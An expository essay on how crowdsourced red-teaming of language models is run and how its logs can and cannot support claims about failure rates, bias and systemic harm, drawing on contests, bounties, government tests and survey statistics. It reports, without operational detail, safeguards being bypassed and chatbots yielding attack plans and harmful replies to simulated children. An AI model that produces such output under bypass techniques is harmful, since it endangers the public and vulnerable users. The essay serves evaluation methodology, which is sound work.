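# Inferring Systemic Harms from Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Conversations

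## How crowdsourced red teaming works and what its records contain

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave badly in order to find its faults. A tester types requests to a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and looks for output that breaks the developer's rules or could hurt someone. In crowdsourced red teaming, the testers are volunteers or paid participants, mostly from outside the developer's staff, and an exercise may involve dozens or thousands of them. Developers use the resulting conversations to repair their models, and researchers use them as evidence of how the models behave.

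The term "red teaming" comes from the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when modelling Soviet behaviour, as Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) recount in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, defined the AI version as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition does not specify who should do the testing. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the red team consisted of handpicked experts, a crowd, or other language models.

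Organisers choose a crowd for several reasons, one of which is the variety of testers. After thousands of attendees at the DEF CON 31 security conference tested models from leading companies in August 2023, Alan Mislove, then at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that people with different backgrounds and expertise must keep testing such systems for unsafe or discriminatory behaviour. Another reason is to involve the public. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), from the research institute Data & Society, describes public participation as a way to make people aware of how generative AI fails and to give priority to community concerns.

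Sometimes the organiser needs a lot of data. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, gathered 38,961 attacks on models built by the AI company Anthropic. Nearly half, 17,739, targeted one of the twelve models, because the researchers wanted those conversations to train a second model that scores how harmless a reply is. The number of attacks on each model therefore doesn't show which model was weakest.

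### The main forms

Exercises differ in how organisers recruit, what they ask participants to do, what they pay for and when the work stops. Most take one of four forms, although organisers mix them freely.

In paid crowdwork, an organiser pays people to complete tasks. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US workers, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers chose their own topics and could complete more than one set. The software assigned them a model at random without telling them which. A more recent design ties part of the pay to results. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers gave 127 remote workers ten assignments each, with each assignment pairing a particular system with a particular type of task. On top of base pay, each assignment carried a bounty, usually $510, split among the workers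 who succeeded at it. Hard tasks therefore paid best, and sharing a winning approach with a colleague reduced a worker's own payout. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, they also know who faced each one and failed, which helps anyone analysing the data.

Public events usually have a time limit and offer little or no money. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise that was open to any resident aged eighteen or over and enrolled 457 people. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a more restricted one in January 2026. According to its *Challenge Report* (2026), institutes in 14 countries nominated more than 80 participants, who had three hours to work through seven puzzles in English and the same seven in a regional language. The first person to solve a puzzle earned the most points, each later solver earned fewer, and the top scorers received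 token prizes. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that crowds under time limits tended to stay with the kinds of harm that were easy to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested.

Prize competitions run for longer and attract specialists. The security company Gray Swan hosts the best known ones on its Arena platform. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000. They tried to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by planting text in the material the agents read. Participants could move freely among 41 scenarios and 13 models, whose names were disguised. Prizes have since grown. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company opened a $300,000 contest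 in October 2026. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because testing agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. Comparing a 2024 contest with a 2026 one therefore also means comparing different groups of participants.

A flaw bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of faults. Software companies have long run them for security holes, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed extending them to bias and safety. OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme of this kind in March 2026. Its rules limit which faults the company will learn about through the programme. A report that outside text can hijack an agent qualifies only if the hijacking succeeds at least half the time, so a fault that appears in one try out of ten does not qualify, even if it could affect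 many users. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, are out of scope. The second DEF CON challenge, in 2024, borrowed from flaw bounties. According to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, participants had to file reports showing that a failure was statistically likely.

Some bounties also stop at the first success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved its $25,000 main prize for the first accepted applicant to defeat the model's safeguards on all five biosafety questions. A payout under such a rule proves that the safeguards can fail, but the winning entry doesn't show how many people tried or for how long.

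Whatever the form, participants work from instructions, and these vary widely. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 works, 38 on human red teaming and the rest on automated methods. They found that instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including length, the expertise required, the time allowed and whether the text defines harm at all. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions in 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Versions with examples of harm had higher success rates, and versions with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. Because the attacker was a program and the five source texts differed from one another in several ways at once, the size of the effect in a human crowd remains uncertain. The Anthropic data support the paper's broader argument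 that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Ganguli and colleagues, whose instructions did not mention attacking the models' ability to write code as a possibility, saw no such attacks, although the training data had included code.

### What a record holds

Suppose an event sets the task "get the model to state a false fact about geography". A participant, Mira, has four conversations with the same model. She can submit a conversation to a judge, the person or program that decides whether the output counts as a failure.

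| Conversation | Messages from Mira | What the model did | Submitted? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Answered correctly throughout | No | None |
| 2 | 2 | Named Sydney as the capital of Australia | Yes | Failure |
| 3 | 6 | Gave a vague but correct answer | Yes | No failure |
| 4 | 3 | Gave a wrong length for a river, which Mira did not notice | No | None |

The judge confirmed one failure, which is one in fifteen messages, one in four conversations, one in two submissions, or one in one tasks, since Mira had only one task and completed it. A report could give any of these figures as the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts (or of goals) that a judge counts as failures of the model. None of the figures includes Conversation 4, which is also a real failure.

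Real collections have the same layers. Dziemian and colleagues distinguish a chat, in which a participant tries something and sees the agent's response, from a submission, in which the participant asks for a verdict. After removing exact duplicates, they had 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The success rate was therefore 3.2% of chats, or 12.8% of submissions. The gap between such rates can be much wider when people keep trying until something works. In *IH-Challenge*, workers made about 33 attempts per task against OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks they attempted, but on only 1.5% of individual attempts.

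A typical record contains the participant's prompts, the model's outputs, the identity of the model, the task and a verdict. The Anthropic collection is unusually well documented. Each of its entries has nine fields:

- the transcript;
- the size of the model and its type;
- the participant's description of what they were trying to do, and their own rating of their success from 0 to 4;
- automated harmlessness scores for the transcript and for the description;
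- an anonymous participant number, and a marker for the platform that supplied the worker.

Reviewers also added topic tags to a random sample of 1,000 entries. The participant number is the only way to tell that about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks.

Even a full record has to be read alongside the design of the exercise. At every turn, the software showed Anthropic's crowdworkers two candidate replies and asked them to pick the more harmful one. Ganguli and colleagues did this partly because it doubled the chances of catching a bad reply, so a success rate from their data probably overstates how often someone would get a harmful reply if they made the same requests and saw only one reply each time.

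According to *BountyBench* (2025), a report to a conventional software bounty has a title, a description of the fault and the steps needed to reproduce it. Staff may then exchange messages with the finder for weeks or months before they accept it. The report describes a fault that the finder believes will recur and, unlike a log, usually leaves out how the finder discovered it.

### What a record lacks

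People who declined to take part do not appear in the data. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 people, counted by participation in its Discord channel, while 464 entered the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. The two figures measure different things, but most of that community is evidently absent from the results. Information about those who did take part is often limited too. Ganguli and colleagues have survey answers on age, education and ethnicity from 115 of their 324 workers, and they cannot link those answers to the attacks because they collected the data anonymously.

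Many failed attempts also go unrecorded. An event platform can store every message typed into it, but bounty hunters don't file reports on attacks that fail, and participants may practice on another system before entering a contest. Successful attacks can also be missing. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a whole class of them that does not appear in the published data.

Researchers also withhold some records when they publish. Before releasing their collection, Ganguli and colleagues deleted every entry that a filter flagged as possibly containing personal information, such as addresses or identity numbers. This sensible precaution reduces the evidence on one harm, the disclosure of private details. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 successful attacks, all against one family of open models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the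 open ones, and government institutes in the UK and the US received the full set. Gray Swan also runs private contests, whose participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

The most consequential gap in red-teaming logs is that they contain no ordinary conversations, since every participant was trying to elicit harmful behavior. The logs therefore can't show how often a harm reaches the public. That requires a base rate, meaning how often the harm occurs in a stated population of ordinary conversations. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attackers could read the agent's whole preceding conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers would seldom have this information, so the researchers present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not as a measure of how often attacks occur in the world.

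### Harms in one output and harms across many

Some harms cannot be detected from a single record. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) distinguish instance harms from distributional harms. A single output or interaction, such as one containing a slur, can cause an instance harm by itself. A distributional harm arises from outputs in aggregate. Their example is a model that writes "he was a doctor". The sentence is fine by itself, but if the model refers to doctors as male more often than as any other gender when the context has not specified one, the pattern could be harmful. Detecting it requires examining many outputs together.

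The two kinds of harm call for different measurements. It may make sense to count slurs and try to reduce the number. For the doctor example, an analyst has to compare a quantity between groups, such as how often the model uses each pronoun. Crowdsourced red teaming suits the first kind much better, because its basic unit is a conversation that a participant can submit and a judge can mark. When Rauh and colleagues sorted existing test sets by the type of harm they measure, they classed an early collection of adversarial chatbot dialogues written by crowdworkers under instance harm. A participant who sees the model write "he was a doctor" has nothing to submit. The same is true of a thousand participants who each see it once, although their transcripts together might contain the evidence.

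Even for instance harms, a large number of confirmed failures is hard to interpret. One genuine transcript proves that a model can fail in a certain way under certain conditions. Ten thousand may show that the fault is widespread, or that the prize was large and one approach spread quickly among the entrants. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) warns companies that a rise in harmful outputs may mean only that they have expanded their testing. This leaves open when many single transcripts support a claim about the model in general.

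## Stating the claim and the population it concerns

People who report on red teaming make at least five different claims about a model, and a set of transcripts that amply supports one may be useless for another. The table uses Mira's geography task as the example.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | The model can name Sydney as the capital of Australia | One genuine transcript, the version and settings of the model, and a competent judge who confirms the failure |
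| The failure is systematic | The model often names the largest city when the capital is somewhere else | A defined class of requests; a sample from that class, including requests the model handles well; repeated runs; the developer's account of how the model should behave |
| Model A fails more than model B | Model A makes this mistake more often than model B | The same requests, conditions and success criteria for both models, and a judge who is equally accurate on both |
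| The model treats one group worse | The model makes more such mistakes for people who write in Swahili than for people who write in English | Many outputs for each group, from requests that differ only in the group |
| The failure occurs at a given rate in ordinary use | One in 2,000 ordinary conversations about geography contains a wrong capital | A sample of ordinary conversations, or test results weighted to resemble them |

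A claim that a failure can happen concerns a single event. The other four claims concern a population, meaning the whole set of requests, conversations or users that the claim is about. Each of these claims does not necessarily depend on the one before. If two models take the same unusually hard test, comparing their failure rates can be sound for that test even if neither rate is close to the rate in ordinary use. A developer with a good sample of ordinary conversations could know how often a failure occurs without knowing whether the cases share a cause.

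Organisers often leave the choice of claim open. Feffer and colleagues list questions for planning an exercise, including whether the aim is to illustrate a handful of possible vulnerabilities, find a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. In the six exercises they examined, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. A broad aim is reasonable when nobody can list all the ways a model might fail. But it leaves the population undefined, so anyone who later calculates a success rate from the transcripts has to work out which population the rate describes.

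### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), provides a framework for defining the claim and its population. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a target quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. The estimand is a number about a defined population, and nobody observes it directly.

They explain the idea with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. The difference is a fact about the people in the trial. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better also assumes that the difference would hold among other patients with the disease, and that three-year survival is the right measure of "better", although side effects and cost may matter too. A researcher makes the same two assumptions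 when concluding that one attack method is more effective than another because it succeeded 65% of the time and the other 40%.

In red teaming, three components define the target quantity:

- the success criteria, which determine what outputs count as a failure of the model;
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests are of interest and how much weight each one has;
- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

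The target quantity is α = P(s = 1), the probability that an attack made under conditions C, on a goal drawn at random from the distribution D, meets the success criteria s. An analyst also has to decide how to combine attempts into a result for each goal, since counting a goal as met when any one of 392 replies succeeds gives a far higher figure than judging a single reply. Changing s, D, C or the way attempts are combined produces a different quantity, even if it is still called the attack success rate.

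Researchers can only approximate s, using a judge who applies the criteria more or less accurately, and D, using a list of prompts that represents the goals more or less well. In an automated test, others can at least inspect the list. Crowdsourced collections are harder to fit into the framework because the participants often choose the goals. In the Anthropic collection, the most active workers largely determined the goals, and workers rated their own success. An analyst could define a target quantity that fits this collection, such as the chance that an attack by a similar worker under the same rules earns a high rating, but few people would want to know that number for its own sake.

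Goals are usually clearer in prize contests because the organisers write the tasks. But when participants can move freely among tasks, as in the contest Dziemian and colleagues analysed, their choices still determine how much each task contributes to the overall rate.

### Two requirements for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence: it must make sense to compare the target quantities. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would plainly fail this requirement, and enrolling more patients would not fix it. Red-teaming reports can contain the same mistake without readers noticing. In the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, someone who compared one model's success rate per chat with another's rate per submission could find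 a fourfold difference even if the models were identical.

The second requirement, measurement validity, is that the observed rates accurately measure the target quantities. Rates can fail this requirement because the judge makes more errors on one model's outputs than on the other's, or because the prompts do not represent the goals. Confidence intervals do not account for these problems because they describe only how much a rate might vary from sample to sample. A large sample of unsuitable prompts therefore gives a stable but incorrect rate.

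Clear definitions are necessary but do not guarantee a useful measure. As the researchers point out, a test could define a failure as any output that contains the word "hibiscus". Judges would agree on every case, but the resulting failure rate would not measure safety.

Their example of unsuitable prompts is a published set of 160 "harmful" requests by Chu and colleagues, with ten for each of 16 categories that the usage policies of major AI companies restrict. When Chu and colleagues asked directly, without using any attack, compliance ranged from 31% for one version of Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid a model to give.

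Chouldechova and colleagues then looked at the ten requests in the category of political activities. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's explicit ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering one of the ten requests would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two did not violate it. A model that answered all ten would therefore score 100% on the test, but its true rate of violations would be between 10% and 80%, depending on how the borderline cases are judged.

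The audit is strong evidence against one headline result. It covers a single category in a single set of prompts, which the researchers chose to illustrate their argument, so it does not show how common the problem is in other sets. Readers could also dispute some of the verdicts, since the researchers were interpreting someone else's policy.

Better prompts would not remove every borderline case. Feffer and colleagues separate harms on which people broadly agree from "dissentive risks", whose outcomes are complex or contested. Stereotyping and hate speech are dissentive risks. For a factual error, such as naming the wrong capital, an analyst can write down agreed criteria and check how accurately a judge applies them. But people disagree about what counts as hate speech, so two teams could apply different definitions to the same transcripts, report rates of 5% and 20%, and both be correct.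 A rate for a contested harm is therefore hard to interpret unless the report states whose definition the judges used.

### When one example is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that much red teaming does not need this framework. Testers often want an example that shows a failure is possible (an existence proof), or want to discover kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Chouldechova and colleagues' argument applies most directly to people who turn red-teaming results into rates and compare them.

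The case for existence proofs is good. If a developer says that its model will never do something, a single genuine counterexample refutes the claim. Engineers can often start repairing a fault without knowing how frequent it is, and for the gravest harms one successful attack may be reason enough to act. Feffer and colleagues cite two earlier writers on security, Wood and Duggan, who held that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about the vulnerabilities they know of. Measurement can also limit discovery. An organiser who gave every participant the same fixed list of requests would get a cleaner rate but miss the attacks that only an unsupervised crowd would think of.

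This defence covers an organiser who only publishes examples, but not one who adds that the model failed in 12% of conversations and is therefore less safe than a competitor's. An exercise that finds no failures also does not show that none exist. For a transcript to serve as an existence proof, it must be genuine and the output must be harmful in fact, not only in appearance. The finding applies only to the version of the model that the testers used.

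### Two reports from November 2026

Two widely discussed tests of chatbots, neither of them crowdsourced, show how much a finding can differ from the claim it supports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Artificial Intelligence*, which became public on 18 November 2026. Its investigators asked two of the platforms for help with an attack using explosives and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced detailed information within 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards in every case, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. They then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the information was viable.

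This is good evidence that the failure can happen on each of the four platforms. The check by experts matters most, because an attack plan can look alarming and still be useless. The finding applies to the versions available in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO their products had since improved. The tests can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

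The evidence that the failure is systematic is weaker, though not negligible. FedScoop reports that GAO ran one test on each platform. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the investigators had decided to end a test once they obtained potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. A single success reveals little about frequency, since even a method that works one time in twenty will sometimes work on the first try. Four successes in four tests are harder to attribute to luck, since a success rate of 47% would produce that result only about once in twenty times. This calculation treats the platforms as interchangeable and the tests as independent, so it supports a claim about leading chatbots as a group, facing persistent investigators and two particular scenarios, but not about any individual chatbot.

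GAO's tests cannot be used to rank the models. Each platform faced only one scenario, all four failed, and GAO did not publish which company's platform produced which result. Anthropic nevertheless objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop.

They also provide no rate for ordinary use, although figures that look like rates soon appeared. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policies. GAO's result for the same platform is one success in one test, or 100%. The two figures use different units and different success criteria. OpenAI compared each response with its own policies, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole was viable. GAO's criterion is more relevant to whether a determined person could obtain a plan. Neither figure estimates how often people make such requests.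 Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, told reporters that without action by Congress a major attack planned with AI was a question of when, not if. That prediction depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and are able to, which GAO did not measure.

The second report, *Safety Not Found*, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate, does contain a rate. The group's researchers posed as children to test OpenAI's child safety promises. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which calls the group the Center for Countering Digital Harm, reports that 41% of ChatGPT's responses were harmful. The figure rose to 82% when the researchers used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards. In one case, the chatbot wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

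The 41% figure is the share of harmful responses in a test that concentrated on self-harm, suicide and emotional dependence. A parent could easily mistake it for the chance that a child who uses ChatGPT gets a harmful answer. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the messages children send resembled the test prompts and the rest drew harmless replies, the rate across all messages would be about 0.4%, which could still affect many children. Nobody can convert the 41% into a rate for ordinary use without knowing the real proportion of such messages.

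The Center's findings show that the failures can happen and give some support to the claim that they are systematic. OpenAI had promised safeguards on these subjects, which provides a documented standard for comparison, and 41% is far higher than those promises would suggest. How strongly the figure supports that claim depends on the number of prompts, how the researchers chose them and who judged the responses. Newsroom America gives none of these details.

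Independent tests support one of the Center's findings, that ChatGPT almost always failed to notify parents when a child appeared to be in crisis. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* had described a similar failure. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, and no alerts arrived. Two groups reaching the same result with separate tests is better evidence of a systematic flaw than a high percentage from either one. The institute also sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched its teen mode, and reported that some protections held up while others got worse. These results can be used to compare the two versions if the testers used the same prompts and judged the answers the same way both times.

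The Center's two percentages also form a comparison, but between requests with and without bypass techniques rather than between models. If the researchers sent the same requests both ways, the rise from 41% to 82% measures the effect of those techniques. How much this matters for real children depends on how many of them would try such techniques. The figures can't show that ChatGPT treats children worse than adults, or no more carefully, because that would require sending matching requests from adult accounts.

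The Center said the stakes were too high for safeguards to fail even once. By that standard, the goodbye letter would be enough evidence without the percentage. The percentage matters to a regulator who wants to know whether ChatGPT is worse than its competitors or whether next year's version is better, but answering either question requires a second test with the same criteria, requests and conditions.

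## Correcting for who takes part and what they try

Two exercises with the same success criteria can produce different failure rates because different people took part and tried different things. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people or requests in a dataset differ from those the claim is about. In crowdsourced red teaming, it can enter at every step from the call for participants to the release of the data.

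### Where selection enters

Who enrols can raise or lower the failure rate. People who sign up for a prize contest tend to know more about fooling models than most users do, which raises the rate. An event for beginners may lower it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* quotes a participant at a community event in Tulsa who described the skill in the room as "level zero to level one". The rate also falls when whole groups are absent, because nobody looks for the failures that affect them. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) notes that most red teamers in earlier studies were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most red teaming is in English.

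According to Weidinger and colleagues, participants who can choose their tasks drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. This raises the overall failure rate and leaves the harder tasks with few attempts. Letting participants choose the model can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail in 30% of experts' conversations and 5% of beginners'. If experts account for 80% of the conversations with A but 20% of those with B, A's overall failure rate is 25% and B's is 10%. Disguising the models' names, as Dziemian and colleagues did, makes experts and beginners less likely to choose different models.

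Prizes raise the measured rate of harms that are easy to recognise and draw effort away from subtle ones, which then look rarer than they are. Payment per task also rewards speed. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* reports that some of Anthropic's crowdworkers reused one template with small changes, giving little thought to whether the attack was useful. That template then counts many times in the overall success rate and can raise or lower it.

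Giving up early can raise the success rate per attempt, even though it lowers the share of tasks that people complete. Suppose everyone tries an easy task with a 50% chance of success per attempt and a hard one with a 5% chance. If they keep trying until they succeed, they need on average two attempts at the easy task and 20 at the hard one, so the overall rate is two successes in 22 attempts, or 9%. If they give up after two attempts at each task, the rate is about 25%, because they make far fewer unsuccessful attempts at the hard task.

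Letting participants choose what to submit usually raises the failure rate, since they submit their most promising conversations. But they may also keep a failure to themselves. Contracted testers interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* said they had often decided not to report a safety problem to the company that hired them, in case a non-disclosure agreement later stopped them from writing about it.

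Finally, the apparent failure rate depends on which conversations the organiser releases. A published set of only successful attacks has a failure rate of 100%, regardless of the model. Deleting conversations that contain personal details, as Ganguli and colleagues did, lowers the apparent rate of privacy failures.

An analyst who sees only the final rate can't tell how far these effects cancel out. The upward effects are probably larger in most exercises, because participants are trying to make the model fail. But the rate may well be too low for harms to people who are not represented among the participants.

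### Why a larger crowd does not help

Thousands of participants might seem to make up for an unrepresentative crowd. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between a sample average and the population average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies between people. ρ is the correlation between taking part and the outcome across the whole population. It is zero if people with the outcome are as likely to take part as everyone else.

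The formula follows from the covariance between taking part and the outcome. Divided by f, that covariance equals the sample average minus the population average. The covariance also equals ρ multiplied by the standard deviations of the two variables. Taking part is a yes-or-no variable, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula. The derivation uses only algebra, so the formula holds for any sample, however people came to be in it.

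Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 2% of them receive a false medical claim in a given month. An organiser persuades 2,244 users to hand over that month's conversations. The correlation between handing them over and having received a false claim is 0.001.

- The sampled fraction f is 0.00002244, so √((1 − f) / f) is 211.1.
- The standard deviation σ is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 0.14.
- The error is 0.001 × 211.1 × 0.14, or 0.0296, which is about 3 percentage points.

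The organiser would therefore find a rate of about 5% when the true rate is 2%. Meng also shows how to convert such an error into an effective sample size, which is the number of people chosen at random who would give an equally accurate estimate. For the 2,244 volunteers, it is roughly f / ((1 − f)ρ²), or 22.

In this example, even a correlation of 0.001 means that users who received a false claim were about two and a half times as likely to take part as other users. Because so few users take part and so few receive a false claim, the correlation could not exceed 0.033 even if every participant had received one.

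The usual 95% confidence interval would run from 4.1% to 5.9% and miss the true rate. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would shrink the interval by about two-thirds, but the observed rate would stay near 5% if affected users were still two and a half times as likely to join (in the formula, ρ rises along with f). Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes us more confident in a wrong estimate.

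The size of the population also matters, which is unusual in sampling. With the same correlation and 2,244 participants but only a million users, the error would be 0.3 points, about what chance alone produces in a random sample of that size. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) explains that people trust large samples partly because a sample covering 99% of a population can hardly be far wrong. But the volunteers in the example are only 0.002% of users.

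Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. The calculation also needs the true figure from an outside source. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the official count of COVID-19 vaccinations to check three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a wave, overestimated it by 14. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a wave, was off by 4.2 points. At one point in April, the Facebook estimate was no more accurate than an estimate from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

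The official count has errors too, but even a 10% error, the largest Bradley and colleagues considered, could not explain gaps this large. The panel's small size does not explain its accuracy, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who lacked them.

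The large surveys were sometimes poor at comparisons too, so a biased crowd may not rank models reliably either. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states by uptake had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. By May, the correlation had risen to 0.78.

Red teaming is harder to correct than any of these surveys. Meng's formula describes errors from who is in the sample, and it requires an accurate value for each person. A participant who spends an hour trying to get a model to make false medical claims records a different outcome from the one she would get in ordinary use. Even a perfectly random sample of users, asked to attack a model, would show only how often ordinary users succeed when they attack it.

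### Assigning tasks and recruiting people

Bias at a single stage of selection can bias the whole sample. Household Pulse drew households at random from the addresses for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email, about 81% of the total. Bradley and colleagues point out that if the missing addresses differ from the rest, the random draw does not correct the bias. Similarly, if an organiser lets volunteers enrol and then assigns their tasks at random, the random assignment does not correct for bias in who enrolled.

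Random assignment is still worthwhile because it removes the bias that comes from participants' own choices. If the organiser in the earlier example had assigned models A and B at random, each would have been tested by a similar mix of experts and beginners, and their rates would have differed only by chance. The comparison holds for that crowd, but a crowd with a different mix could reverse the ranking if one model resists beginners better and the other resists experts better.

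The STAR method assigns more of the task at random than most methods do. Weidinger and colleagues had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Software wrote the instructions for each conversation by randomly picking the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target. Participants chose their own topic but had to commit to it before they began. The researchers paid them for their time, so they didn't earn more by rushing.

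The resulting conversations clustered around the topics the instructions emphasised, mostly gender stereotypes, racial bias and medical topics. Instructions were more open for Anthropic's collection and the 2023 DEF CON event, but those conversations also clustered, around malicious requests and personal data, which the organisers had not singled out as main targets. Open instructions evidently do not guarantee broad coverage. This comparison used existing collections rather than an experiment, so differences between the crowds and the models may explain part of the result.

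Detailed assignments have drawbacks. Weidinger and colleagues used only five parameters because people can keep only so many in mind, and they warn that experts may find it harder to use their skills under such instructions. The required sample also grows quickly as categories are added. An analyst who wants 100 conversations for each of ten groups in each of five kinds of use needs 5,000. If participants abandon assignments they dislike, their preferences will again affect which conversations are collected, so organisers should record every assignment, including those that produced nothing.

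Quotas address enrolment by setting a target number of participants for each group. STAR aimed for an even spread across gender and ethnicity, but the researchers could not recruit enough people who were non-binary, Asian and male, or Hispanic and male. Even filling every quota would not have made the sample random. A quota can ensure that a tenth of participants are over 65, but the people over 65 who volunteer for a red-teaming event probably know more about computers than most people their age.

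Matching brings in people from the group that a harm concerns. In STAR, members of the targeted group carried out about half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders the rest. Success did not differ significantly between members and outsiders. Two judges, normally members of the targeted group, rated each conversation. If their ratings differed by two or more steps on a four-point scale, a third person read their reasons and gave another rating. STAR also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison.

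Members of the targeted group were more likely than outsiders to find a hate speech violation (50% of cases versus 41%). For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For both harms combined, the paper reports 45% for members and either 30% or 39% for outsiders, depending on the passage. Neither outsider figure is consistent with the 41% reported for each harm separately, so the separate results are more reliable.

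These results support matching judges more strongly than they support matching attackers. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people affected by a harm have the most legitimate view of whether it occurred. On that argument, matching judges changes the success criteria, and therefore the quantity being estimated, but does not make the crowd more like the public.

### Weighting and the requests nobody tried

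Analysts use weighting to try to correct for an unrepresentative sample after collecting the data. In post-stratification, they divide participants into groups, calculate a rate for each group, and average those rates, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

Suppose 80% of the participants in an event are programmers, but programmers make up only 10% of the chatbot's users. The model fails in 10% of the programmers' conversations and 4% of everyone else's. If each participant has the same number of conversations, the raw failure rate is 8.8%. Weighting each group by its share of users gives (0.1 × 10%) + (0.9 × 4%), or 4.6%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because most of the weight now falls on the few non-programmers. The standard formula for the effective sample size divides the number of participants by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights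 divided by their mean. With these weights, 1,000 participants give an effective sample size of about 246.

The weighted figure is right only if the non-programmers who took part resemble those who stayed away. That assumption can fail badly. Household Pulse weighted its responses by education, race, age and sex, and still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May 2021. To see how much the choice of weights mattered, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos panel by only age and gender, as the Facebook survey mainly did. The error grew by one point, but the estimate was still only two points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. The panel's accuracy evidently owed more to careful recruitment than to careful weighting.

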